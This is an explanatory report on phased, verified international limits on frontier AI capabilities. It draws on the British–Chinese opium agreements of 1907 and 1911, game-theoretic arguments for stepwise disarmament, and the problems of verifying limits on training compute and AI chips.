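# Phased, verified limits on dangerous AI capabilities: precedents and verification

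## What a phased, verified limit is

A phased, verified limit is an agreement between rivals to cap or reduce something dangerous in stages, with each stage depending on proof that the other side complied with the previous one. Governments have applied this method, with varying strictness, to opium, missiles, chemical weapons and the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Interest in applying it to artificial intelligence rose in 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Such proposals usually cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

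### The six parts

A phased, verified limit has six parts. The table defines each part and gives an example from an invented case in which two rival states, A and B, agree to shrink their fleets of heavy bombers.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | What the parties count | One heavy bomber, whatever its age or load |
| Baseline | The quantity from which they measure cuts | Bombers owned on 1 January of the first year: 1,000 for A, 600 for B |
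| Schedule | The size and date of each stage | A cut of 20% of the baseline each year for three years: A goes to 800, 600 and 400, B to 480, 360 and 240 |
| Condition for the next stage | What has to be true before the next cut falls due | Each side has confirmed that the other is at or below its ceiling |
| Means of checking | How each side finds out | Lists of airfields, ten short-notice visits a year, and wrecks that stay in the open for satellites to photograph |
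| Response to a violation | What the other side may do | For an excess of up to 20 aircraft, wait 60 days while the owner scraps them; for a larger excess or a refusal of a visit, suspend its own next cut; after 180 days, leave the agreement |

Suppose that at the end of the first year B's inspectors count 830 bombers on A's airfields, 30 above the ceiling. B keeps its 480 bombers and does not start the cut to 360. B has scrapped 120 of the 360 bombers it promised to, and A has scrapped 170 of its promised 600. Both still have most of their fleets, and they are arguing over a known number of bombers under a rule both accepted beforehand.

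Small changes in wording can change these figures considerably. If each cut were 20% of what remained, instead of 20% of the baseline, A would go to 800, 640 and 512, and would finish with 112 more bombers than under the table's schedule. The figures also depend on the baseline date. If the negotiators announced it a year ahead and A built another 100 bombers in that year, each of A's ceilings would rise by a tenth and its final fleet would be 440.

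The condition for moving to the next stage makes the promise reciprocal, but it works only if compliance can be checked reliably. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote a proposal for a long pause in AI training, told the science magazine Nautilus that his group assumes two states that do not trust each other, each willing to pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing. Verification therefore serves the inspected state as well as the inspector, since a state that cannot prove its compliance has little to offer in a bargain.

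*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides AI agreements more coarsely, into three parts: rules, an institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspection. It analyses the mechanisms up to the point where a violation is detected and leaves open what response should follow. An actual agreement would have to settle that response. Otherwise, in the bomber case, B would know about the 30 extra aircraft but have no agreed way to respond.

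### Measures that resemble it

A freeze holds quantities at their current levels. A would keep 1,000 bombers and B would keep 600 for as long as the freeze lasted, which favors A. An open letter in March 2023 called for a short freeze in AI development. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with one level, one duration and no later stage.

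An immediate ban sets the limit at zero on a single date. Even with a precise unit of measurement and good inspectors, neither side can see how the other handles a small cut before making the full cut itself.

Non-proliferation rules determine who may have a weapon or technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, but sets no numerical limit on the arsenals of the five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Export controls are even more one-sided, because a supplier's government can impose them without the buyer's consent. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China without any commitment from China in return, and without accepting a limit itself.

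A company can also pause by itself. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its biggest training run for a few weeks after it found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision admirable but fragile, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, and because OpenAI's own safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. No rival had to match the pause, and OpenAI alone decided when it ended. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes a joint version, in which all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume once they have analysed the danger and taken precautions. That scheme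 has a condition for moving on but no schedule of cuts, since a test result triggers it, and its parties are companies rather than rival states.

### Stocks and flows

A limit can apply to a stock, the amount that exists at a given moment, or to a flow, the amount made or used in a given period. The bomber agreement limits a stock. A ban on building new bombers would limit a flow, and on its own it would work slowly. If a bomber lasts 20 years and A's fleet has an even spread of ages, A would retire 50 aircraft a year and still own 500 after a decade. A limit on the stock alone would let A replace its 100 oldest bombers with better ones every year. The distinction matters less for a good that people use up within months, such as opium, because a cut in yearly production soon reduces the stock.

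AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers build and run AI models, are durable, so both kinds of limit apply to them. Fithian helped write a proposal for a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, which would limit the flow of new chips before the stock of existing ones. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the older chips once the replacements were widely available. In its first years, the pause would therefore depend on controlling what owners do with chips they already have.

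To verify a limit on the flow of new chips, inspectors have to track them from a handful of factories. A limit on the stock requires inspectors to find chips already in buildings around the world, about 20.2 million of the frontier type according to an Epoch AI estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In pre-training, the first and most general stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. Later stages, together called post-training, change those weights further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks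 and the program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend.

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question, and it does not change the model's weights. A halt to training would therefore leave existing models in use. It also would not recall weights that someone had already copied, since they are ordinary computer files.

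Developers use the same large fleets of chips for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* compares fleets of different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Training demands more of the links between chips than inference does. Chips work in parallel within each training step, but each must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands must work as one machine, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. Even so, most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a report on verification. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates a halt to frontier development.) Counting chips therefore can't establish how much training an owner has done, only how much it could do.

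Training is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and an agreement could cap either the total or the speed. A cluster that performs 10^20 FLOP per second completes a run of 10^27 FLOP in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster a tenth as fast needs a little over three years for the same run. A cap on speed therefore mainly delays large runs, while a cap on the total limits how large any run can be.

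### The size of a current training run

OpenAI itself supplied the number of chips used to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company saying that this was its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirms that it was the company's first run on that many GPUs.

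Fithian, an outsider, told Nautilus that the run "probably" took four to six months. His proposal relies on long runs on many chips being hard to hide, so he has an interest in the answer, but his estimate fits the general pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense. By Fithian's estimate, training Astra took at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months. His colleagues write in Mint that a model significantly beyond Astra's scale would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

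A total in FLOP is harder to give. In July 2026, before Astra, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that frontier training computation was growing roughly fivefold a year. By a rough calculation, 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 150 days at 40% of that peak. Newer chips are faster, so Astra's total is probably higher.

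### Why computation, and what it misses

A limit on capability itself is hard to verify, though it would be the obvious choice because the danger lies in what a model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not those of the UN, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. It adds that methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet prove anything to an outsider. According to MIRI, capability tests are also falling behind the systems they test, as of 2026.

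Computation is easier to limit than data or algorithms. Inspectors can measure it in operations per second, in memory or in the connections between machines. It is also expensive and bulky. Epoch AI estimates that one Anthropic–Amazon data centre, at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. The supply of computation is concentrated too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that those chips need, Koopmanschap and Barten note, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost.

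Limiting training computation would make an agreement easier to check but less accurate, because computation is what MIRI calls a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, once the experiments behind it are included. A rule that counts single runs would miss those experiments, which is a large omission. At all three developers that Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax), final training runs used a small share of research and development computation.

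A fixed ceiling on computation also becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods lower the computation that a given capability requires, an effect known as algorithmic progress. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A capability that takes 8 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 4 × 10^26 next year and 2 × 10^26 the year after, so a ceiling of 2 × 10^26 would block it now but allow it in two years, without anyone breaking a rule. Published proposals for the level at which to prohibit a training run already range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Whichever level the parties chose, a fixed ceiling would permit steadily more capable models, so they would need scheduled reductions just to keep the danger from growing.

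## Conditional annual cuts: the British–Chinese opium agreements of 1907 and 1911

In 1907 Britain and China agreed to end the opium trade between them over ten years. British-ruled India would cut its exports each year by a tenth of the starting quantity, and China would cut its own poppy growing in the same proportion. The first three years, 1908 to 1910, were a trial, and Britain promised to continue only if China had met its obligations. A second agreement in 1911 confirmed the remaining seven years and added much better procedures for checking compliance.

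The Indian government auctioned opium to private merchants, who shipped it to China, at first in violation of Chinese law. China legalised the import in 1858, during its second war with Britain, and its provinces then began to tax and encourage local poppy growing. By 1905 China was producing eight times as much opium as it imported, according to *Harms Caused by China's 1906-17 Opium Suppression Intervention* (Windle, 2013). Cutting Indian exports alone would therefore have left most of the supply in place, while a Chinese ban on poppies alone would have given the market to Indian opium.

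### The bargain of 1907

China acted first, with an imperial decree in September 1906 that ordered the gradual suppression of opium. The regulations under it required provincial governors to license growers and reduce the area under poppy by a ninth each year. Two months later the governors received orders to halve the area within two years.

China approached Britain only then, in November 1906, when four ministers of the Chinese foreign ministry brought a list of proposals to Sir John Jordan, the British minister in Peking. Jordan (1906) telegraphed to London that they wanted imports of Indian opium to fall by a tenth each year from the average of 1901 to 1905, in step with Chinese production. They also wanted to post an official in Calcutta to watch the auctions and packing and verify how much opium left for export.

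John Morley, the British minister responsible for India, set out the reply in Parliament in July 1907. Hansard (1907) records that Britain accepted the cuts up to 1910 and would continue them in later years "on proof" that China had done its share. The Chinese official could come to Calcutta, provided he had no power to interfere. India had already limited the poppy area in Bengal to 562,000 acres for 1907–08, down from an average of 615,000 in the five years before 1906–07. It had also lowered its monthly sales of Bengal opium from 4,400 chests to 4,000, and planned to lower them to 3,900 in 1908.

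Britain had fought for this trade, or at least with it in the background, so its willingness to give it up needs explaining. *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14* (Newman, 1989) examines the motives in London and the Indian government's role. Exports had peaked at 94,835 chests in 1879–80 and were well below that when the talks began, though Newman puts the Indian government's opium receipts at 34 million rupees even in 1907–08. Windle adds that the British public had come to see opium as a danger to health, and that missionaries had pressed the government to support Chinese prohibition.

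Gibbon (2014), in *Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control*, argues that during the years of the agreements Britain no longer sought to defend its income from opium exports to China, and that moral, political and commercial concerns lay behind its commitment to end the exports. Many historians have assumed instead that revenue decided British opium policy throughout. Officials did want assurance that China would cut too. On this reading, Britain was prepared to lose the trade only if Chinese growers did not take it over, which fits the conditions it attached.

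### The dispute over the baseline

The two governments still had to agree on the quantity from which to measure the cuts. India proposed 51,000 chests a year, its figure for exports. China proposed 42,320, the number its customs had recorded as imports. In January 1908 China offered the midpoint, 46,660 chests, with a cut of 4,660 a year. The table shows what each proposal would have allowed, with totals calculated by adding the yearly ceilings.

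| Baseline (chests) | Annual cut | Ceiling in 1908 | Ceiling in 1910 | Total allowed, 1908–1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,320 (China) | 4,232 | 38,088 | 29,624 | 190,440 |
| 46,660 (compromise) | 4,660 | 42,000 | 32,680 | 210,300 |
| 51,000 (India) | 5,100 | 45,900 | 35,700 | 229,500 |

India's proposal had the largest annual cut but was the most lenient, because it started from a higher figure. Every ceiling before the last year was therefore higher too, and over the decade it allowed about 39,000 more chests than China's proposal, or nearly a year's imports by the Chinese count. Its 1908 ceiling would have been above the 42,320 chests that China said it was importing, so by China's figures the first cut would not have required any reduction in imports.

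Jordan (1908) thought that the Chinese had misunderstood the whole question by assuming that an export figure of 51,000 meant 8,680 more chests arriving in China. He presented the Indian scheme as a limit on exports to all countries, and some of that opium went elsewhere. His argument has some merit. If 83% of the exports counted in India reached China every year (42,320 out of 51,000), cutting exports by 5,100 chests would reduce China's imports by 4,232, exactly the cut that China had asked for.

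But the share reaching China could change, since merchants decided where to send the opium they bought. A further 16,000 chests a year, sold for other markets, were also outside the schedule in practice. In 1909 the price of Indian opium in China rose higher than ever before, partly because dealers were stockpiling in case of prohibition, and some of the chests sold for other markets went to China instead. Chinese customs counted 42,136 chests of Indian opium that year, while the schedule provided for 40,800 after two annual cuts. The amount imported was almost exactly the baseline China had originally proposed.

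China had already given way on 24 January 1908, when it accepted 51,000 chests and a cut of 5,100 a year without modification. It had concluded that it could not itself restrict imports at the treaty ports, the harbours it had opened to foreign trade by treaty. Only India could hold the opium back, so China had to accept a count made in India.

### Counting poppies

India's cuts were fairly easy to check because its export opium passed through a small number of public sales, but China's were harder because they covered farmland across a very large country.

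At first the British relied on what their consuls happened to hear. Jordan (1907) forwarded a memorandum that a member of his staff had compiled from consular reports on enforcement in the provinces. Two years later his colleague Max Muller compiled a much longer survey, which Jordan sent to London with a covering letter (Jordan, 1909, *Despatches from His Majesty's Minister at Peking*). Max Muller found official Chinese statements too optimistic and the consuls' reports mostly impressionistic. He trusted the missionaries more, partly because they contradicted one another.

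China had promised figures for the area under poppy but never supplied them. At an international opium conference in Shanghai in February 1909, the Chinese delegation admitted that the country had neither the land records nor the administrative machinery to produce them. It instead offered several estimates of output in piculs (a picul is about 60 kilograms). For 1906, the Board of Revenue gave 148,100 piculs, while an estimate built on customs officers' reports gave 584,800. A third estimate, by a writer named Morse, put output in 1905 at 370,000. The customs-based figure for 1908 was 367,250, which is 37% below the customs-based figure for 1906, less than 1% below Morse's figure, and more than double the Board of Revenue's.

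Sir Alexander Hosie, a British consular official who said he shared China's aims, criticized the customs-based estimates in detail at the conference. In Anhui province, an official had reported about 3,000 piculs and reductions of 50 to 80% in some districts, so the compilers had doubled the figure to estimate output in 1906. They had also reckoned that production in Yunnan had halved, and on that basis had cut their estimates for Sichuan, Shaanxi and Gansu by a third, although those provinces had no connection with Yunnan. Britain and China were supposed to make cuts in equal proportion, but nobody knew how much opium China had been producing at the start.

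To avoid measuring percentage cuts, Max Muller proposed that China ban poppy growing outright from a fixed date, province by province, and enforce the ban. He argued that only this method would allow a definite answer at the end of the trial. An inspector who does not know last year's acreage cannot tell whether it has fallen by a tenth, but if the permitted area is zero, a single poppy field is a violation. Chinese officials had independently reached the same view after finding that registering poppy land was unworkable. The gradual national reduction thus became a series of complete provincial bans.

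Inspectors still had to check the fields in person. When Hsi Liang, the viceroy responsible for Yunnan and Guizhou, travelled through Guizhou in March 1909, people near the main roads covered the young poppies with earth for the day. The acting viceroy in Yunnan claimed that production there had fallen by 80 or 90%, but his figure left out semi-independent districts that grew perhaps a fifth of the crop. Jordan therefore sent an acting consul named Rose through the west of the province. Rose found no poppy fields in the districts under direct Chinese rule, but the Shan areas were still growing the crop. He estimated that a region which had once produced about 30,000 piculs would now yield no more than 18,000, a cut of 40%, which was far below the official claim but still very large.

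Six provinces accounted for about four-fifths of the customs-based estimate for 1906. The table compares the Chinese estimates for these provinces with what Max Muller's report concluded from British and missionary evidence in the autumn of 1909.

| Province | Chinese estimate, 1906 (piculs) | Chinese estimate, 1908 (piculs) | British view of the latest crop, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 238,000 | 159,000 | Some decrease in the west, increases in parts of the east |
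| Yunnan | 78,000 | 39,000 | Great reduction, except in semi-independent districts |
| Shaanxi | 50,000 | 33,000 | Apparently more than in 1906 |
| Guizhou | 48,000 | 32,000 | Apparently more than in 1906 |
| Gansu | 34,000 | 23,000 | Apparently more than in 1906 |
| Shanxi | 30,000 | 20,000 | Ban enforced with great success |

The dates do not match exactly, but the Chinese compilers had assumed a cut of a third in three provinces where observers on the spot saw none. In eastern Sichuan, local officials had let farmers plant extra poppy because they expected the season to be the last legal one. Announcing a limit in advance can thus increase production before the limit takes effect.

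Jordan wrote that he had full and reliable information about only two provinces, Shanxi and Yunnan, which British consuls had toured for the purpose. In 1910 Max Muller called for similar tours of the other main producing provinces, and Jordan supported him. Hosie made the journeys in 1910 and 1911 and later published an account of them in *On the Trail of the Opium Poppy* (1914). His official reports covered Shanxi, Shaanxi and Gansu, and later Guizhou. He thought growers in Yunnan had been punished so heavily that they were unlikely to offend again, and he reported that soldiers in Shanxi had killed 20 farmers and wounded 30.

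### The terms of 1911

The trial ended in December 1910 without the statistics that were meant to decide its outcome. Britain continued the arrangement anyway, based on what its officials had seen. The preamble to the British Government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and China relating to Opium* (1911) recognises China's sincerity and its "pronounced success" in reducing production. Bargaining strength may also have mattered. Newman argues that the Chinese had the stronger position in the negotiations, certainly from November 1910, and rejects an earlier account that the British did.

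From 1911 India had to issue a numbered export permit for each chest bound for China. It could issue 30,600 permits that year (the original 51,000 less four cuts of 5,100), and then 5,100 fewer each year until none remained in 1917. A Chinese official received a copy of every permit before shipment and could ask to be present when an Indian official sealed the chest. He could now attend the packing too, but still had no power to interfere. Only a chest with its permit and an unbroken seal could lawfully enter a Chinese port. This addressed the leak of 1909, because a chest sold for another market would arrive without a permit.

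The two governments also had to account for opium already on the way. They agreed to count and label the Indian opium without permits in the treaty ports and the opium in Hong Kong intended for China, and to record whatever else landed at Shanghai and Canton in the next two months. India would then deduct a third of the total from its exports in each of 1912, 1913 and 1914, on top of the regular cut. Merchants could therefore sell their stocks without adding to the overall supply.

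China's progress could now end the trade sooner in two ways. Britain agreed to keep Indian opium out of any province that proved by "clear evidence" that it had suppressed both poppy growing and the import of native opium. It also agreed to end exports altogether before 1917 on "clear proof" that production had stopped throughout China. A governor who enforced a ban could therefore close his own province to Indian opium without waiting for Sichuan or Gansu, although Canton and Shanghai would close last.

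Throughout the seven years, British officials had the right to travel in China and investigate cultivation, accompanied by a Chinese official if China wished, and both governments had to accept their finding. China's representative in India could only observe. This inequality reflected the politics of the time, but also a practical difference, since numbered chests of opium left much less room for dispute than poppy fields in the hills of Guizhou.

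The weakest part of the agreement was its response to violations. Britain could suspend or terminate it if Chinese authorities kept up local restrictions or extra taxes on the wholesale trade in Indian opium. No comparable clause specified what would happen if the inspectors found too much poppy, so Britain had only the general condition that China must make matching cuts.

### How the trade ended

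A revolution that began in October 1911 brought down the imperial government. Poppy growing revived for a time, though not to its 1906 level, until the new republic ordered officials to resume suppression in 1912. Joint British and Chinese investigations also resumed, and by 1913, according to Windle, investigators had declared half the provinces free of opium.

Indian opium could be sold in fewer and fewer places. Unsold stocks built up, and in June 1912 eleven banks and the senior foreign consul in Shanghai appealed to the foreign ministers in Peking. Newman notes that the protests came mainly from the smaller banks and importers. Some Chinese authorities also broke the agreement openly. In Anqing, the capital of Anhui, the governor burnt seven cases of opium belonging to the merchant firm E. D. Sassoon, and Britain sent a consul in a gunboat. Several historians have treated the episode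 as a last echo of the opium wars, but Newman points out that the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, restricted the mission to an inquiry. Britain did not suspend the agreement, although it had grounds to do so.

India stopped exporting opium to China in 1913, four years ahead of schedule. Provinces still had to pass inspection one by one, and arguments over the remaining stocks lasted into 1914. China was declared free of opium at the end of 1917, after a final joint investigation.

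Much more of the reduction came from Chinese enforcement than from the Indian cuts. At 63.5 kilograms a chest, the baseline of 51,000 chests weighed about 3,200 tonnes, and the cuts scheduled up to 1911 together lowered annual exports by about 1,300 tonnes. Windle reports that Chinese production fell by 89%, from an estimated 35,353 tonnes in 1906 to 4,000 in 1911. The 1906 figure is somewhat doubtful because it is the customs-based estimate of 584,800 piculs converted into tonnes. If Morse's 370,000 piculs were nearer the truth, the fall was about 82%. With either estimate, the fall in tonnes was more than ten times as large as the cut in Indian exports.

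The campaign also began before Britain had promised anything, and it made rapid progress before serious inspection started. Thomas Reins, in *Reform, Nationalism and Internationalism* (1991), finds that China had markedly reduced both cultivation and use by the end of 1908. Britain's part was to make the effort worthwhile. With imports falling on a known schedule, a province that destroyed its poppies was no longer simply making room for Indian opium, and after 1911 a successful governor could have his province closed to it. The inspections gave China a way to prove claims that its own statistics could not support. How much less China would have done without all this is impossible to say, but the decree of 1906 suggests that it would have done a good deal. (Some smokers meanwhile turned to opium pills or morphine, which the count of chests and fields did not capture.)

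### The cost to growers and the relapse

The inspectors' reports also recorded how the bans were enforced. Windle reviewed 472 British Foreign Office reports and found that soldiers uprooted crops, burned houses and shot farmers who resisted or replanted. In one district of Hunan, soldiers surrounded 67 farmers in a temple and burned it down, and none escaped. In Jiangxi, a magistrate imposed fines so heavy that families sold their children to pay them. Officials could earn rewards for finishing early and lose their posts or pay for failing, which gave them strong reasons to be ruthless. The reports mention substitute crops only 12 times, though a few provinces handed out seed and Yunnan paid some compensation. Windle acknowledges that milder enforcement may have gone unrecorded, so the reports do not show how typical the worst cases were.

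None of this breached the agreement, which covered only chests of opium and poppy fields. A province that had terrorised its farmers could pass inspection as easily as one that had helped them plant other crops. Rose warned in 1910 that at the first sign of the authorities relaxing, poppies would grow again on land that lay fallow for lack of money and suitable crops.

Several military governors in the south declared independence in 1915 and 1916, President Yuan Shikai died in June 1916, and rival warlords divided the country. The government in Peking eventually controlled only two or three provinces. Many warlords encouraged opium growing to pay for their wars, and some forced farmers to grow it in place of food. Elsewhere farmers chose to grow it because it was profitable, and sided with warlords against civil officials who tried to enforce the ban. When success was declared at the end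 of 1917, the state that had achieved it was already breaking up.

Windle argues that the brutality of the campaign helped cause the collapse by turning growers against the empire and then the republic. There is less evidence for this than for the brutality itself, and it comes largely from one historian's work on Sichuan. The warlords' need for money would explain much of the relapse even if the brutality had no such effect.

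Britain could do little in any case, because its leverage was the cuts it had not yet made, and none remained after 1913. One British consul reported that even protesting to Peking about the new poppy fields was futile, because the government had no power to remove them.

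## Why a reduction is divided into steps

Britain's loss of leverage after its last cut shows a weakness of any agreement that no court can enforce. Each side keeps to the agreement partly to get the concessions the other has yet to make, and dividing a reduction into steps makes that incentive last longer.

### The case for small steps

The argument for dividing a reduction into steps begins with distrust. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer on the US President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote about this in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. He said negotiators on each side read the other's statements in the most threatening way and searched every proposal for a hidden purpose. He concluded that an agreement had to start with low-risk measures that governments could carry out while still suspicious.

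Dividing a reduction into small steps limits what an honest state can lose if another state cheats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays first may find that the other keeps the money. If they divide the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither ever risks more than one payment.

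Each completed step also gives the other side evidence of sincerity. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be sincere or to be planning to cheat, and that a sincere A would always make a costly cut but a cheat would do so only 40% of the time. After seeing A make one such cut, B should raise its estimate that A is sincere from 50% to 71%, and after a second cut to 86%. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses similar uncertainty in a trust game where one player sets the size of a project in each period without knowing the partner's type.

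Finally, steps give each state a reason to comply early, since a state that cheats forfeits the cuts its rival has yet to make. Wiesner thought that agreeing on the whole timetable at the start would also let governments accept small imbalances in a single step, because that step would not be permanent.

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that one side could begin without any agreement. It would make a small conciliatory move, invite a response, and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocated. He named this method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and described it in a 1962 book. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he reasoned that every move in the cold war provoked a matching reaction, so a conciliatory move might draw a conciliatory response.

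According to Harvard's Belfer Center, President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he began his own initiative toward the Soviet Union in 1963. That June, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and a treaty banning such tests followed within two months. But the governments had already been negotiating a test ban for years, so the episode is only modest evidence for Osgood's method.

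### One large cut or ten small ones

Suppose A and B have 100 missiles each. Each missile a state scraps lowers its security by 2 points, and each missile its rival scraps raises it by 3. If both scrap all their missiles, each gains 300 points and loses 200, for a net gain of 100.

If A and B plan a single cut and only B carries it out, A gains 300 points instead of 100, and B loses 200. A has nothing further to lose by cheating because B has no more missiles to scrap. Both can work this out beforehand, so neither disarms.

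Now suppose A and B plan ten cuts of ten missiles, and each can check the other's last cut before making its next. An honest cut is worth 10 points to each side. If A cheats on the first cut, it gains 30 points instead of 10, but B then stops, and A loses the 90 points it would have gained from the other nine cuts.

| | Single cut of 100 | First of ten cuts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain from cheating | 200 | 20 |
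| Later gains forfeited | 0 | 90 |
| Net effect on the cheat | +200 | −70 |
| Loss to the honest side | 200 | 20 |

Cheating on all ten small cuts would still gain A an extra 200 points, but only if B kept disarming without noticing. Whether A gains by cheating therefore depends on how quickly B finds out. If A could cheat for three rounds before B stopped disarming, it would get 90 points, slightly less than the 100 it would get by being honest. With four rounds it would get 120, so cheating would be the better choice from the start.

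### The last-step problem

The incentive to be honest weakens as the schedule nears its end. If A cheats on the seventh cut, it gains 20 extra points and forfeits 30. On the eighth, the two amounts are equal. On the ninth, A would forfeit only 10, and on the tenth it would forfeit nothing.

B can foresee this, and if it expects A to cheat on the tenth cut, it will not make its own. The ninth cut then becomes the last one that matters, so both sides have reason to cheat on it. That removes the reward for honesty on the eighth, and so on back to the first. By strict logic, ten small cuts fail just as one large cut does if both sides know which cut is last.

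Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, show how cooperation can survive if the steps have no fixed end. In their model, two players choose how far to cooperate and can never reverse those choices. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. A player who has been cheated can't take back its earlier cuts and can only refuse to make more. That threat works only while there are cuts left to make, so the players can't go straight to full cooperation and their cuts must never quite finish.

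In the simplest version of the model, the fastest schedule that keeps both players honest leaves a fraction *a*^*t* of the original arsenal after *t* steps, where

*a* = cost of one's own cut ÷ (*d* × benefit of the rival's cut)

and *d* is the value a player places on a gain one step from now, compared with the same gain today. With the costs and benefits above and *d* = 0.9, *a* is 2 ÷ (0.9 × 3), or about 0.74. Each side scraps about 26 missiles in the first step, 19 in the second and 14 in the third, and has scrapped 95 of its 100 after ten. At every step, the gain from holding back exactly equals the value of the cuts still to come.

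The formula also implies that slow verification can make cooperation impossible. Cooperation requires *d* to be greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is two-thirds here. If governments value a gain next year at 0.9 of a gain today, yearly steps meet this condition. If each step took four years to verify, *d* would fall to 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and no schedule would work.

Lockwood and Thomas also find that if the benefits of cooperation taper off smoothly, the cuts stop short of the ideal level, however patient the players are. Near that level, another joint cut brings almost no net benefit, but what a player gains by skipping its own cut does not shrink. In one of their examples, with *d* at 0.8, the players begin at 40% of the ideal level and approach 80% without reaching it.

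These results come from a game with identical players who see each other's moves perfectly and can divide their cuts into steps as small as they like. Governments also care about their reputations and their other dealings with a rival, which continue after the last cut. India ended its opium exports to China four years early, although by the reasoning above it should have been looking for a way to cheat. The last-step problem is therefore better treated as a warning about the incentive to cheat than as a prediction that governments will do so.

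Negotiators can respond to it by leaving each side a small force instead of going to zero, or by continuing inspections after the final cut, along with some benefit that depends on passing them. They can also keep some cuts reversible, for example by storing equipment instead of destroying it. Reversibility increases the gain from cheating, but it also lets the victim retaliate by restoring some of its own weapons. In an extension of their model, Lockwood and Thomas find that the second effect is stronger for small amounts of reversibility.

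An expiry date also creates a last step, unless both sides expect a successor agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, notes that by April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had expired without a replacement.

### Wiesner's inspection curve

The last steps are also the hardest to verify. Wiesner reported estimates that inspectors who relied on physical evidence of past production might be wrong about a country's nuclear stockpile by 50 to 500 large weapons. Fifty hidden weapons would add little against a rival with 1,000, but they could be very dangerous against a rival with 100 and would give the state hiding them a monopoly if its rival had none.

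Inspection therefore has to improve as arsenals shrink. Later writers called this relation the Wiesner curve. If two states will tolerate a hidden force of up to a tenth of the legal one, inspectors must be able to rule out more than 100 hidden weapons when the limit is 1,000, and more than 10 when it is 100. Wiesner concluded that the parties could begin with modest cuts and modest inspection, then cut further as inspection improved.

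Wiesner illustrated the safety of a medium-sized force with 200 missiles in hardened underground sites. An attacker whose missiles had a median error of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of reducing the force to ten. Inspectors could notice a secret build-up of that size without much effort. Wiesner warned that such figures depended heavily on accuracy, which could change. If each attacking missile had a 90% chance of destroying its target, 400 of them would leave about two survivors on average. A limit that is safe now may therefore become unsafe as technology improves.

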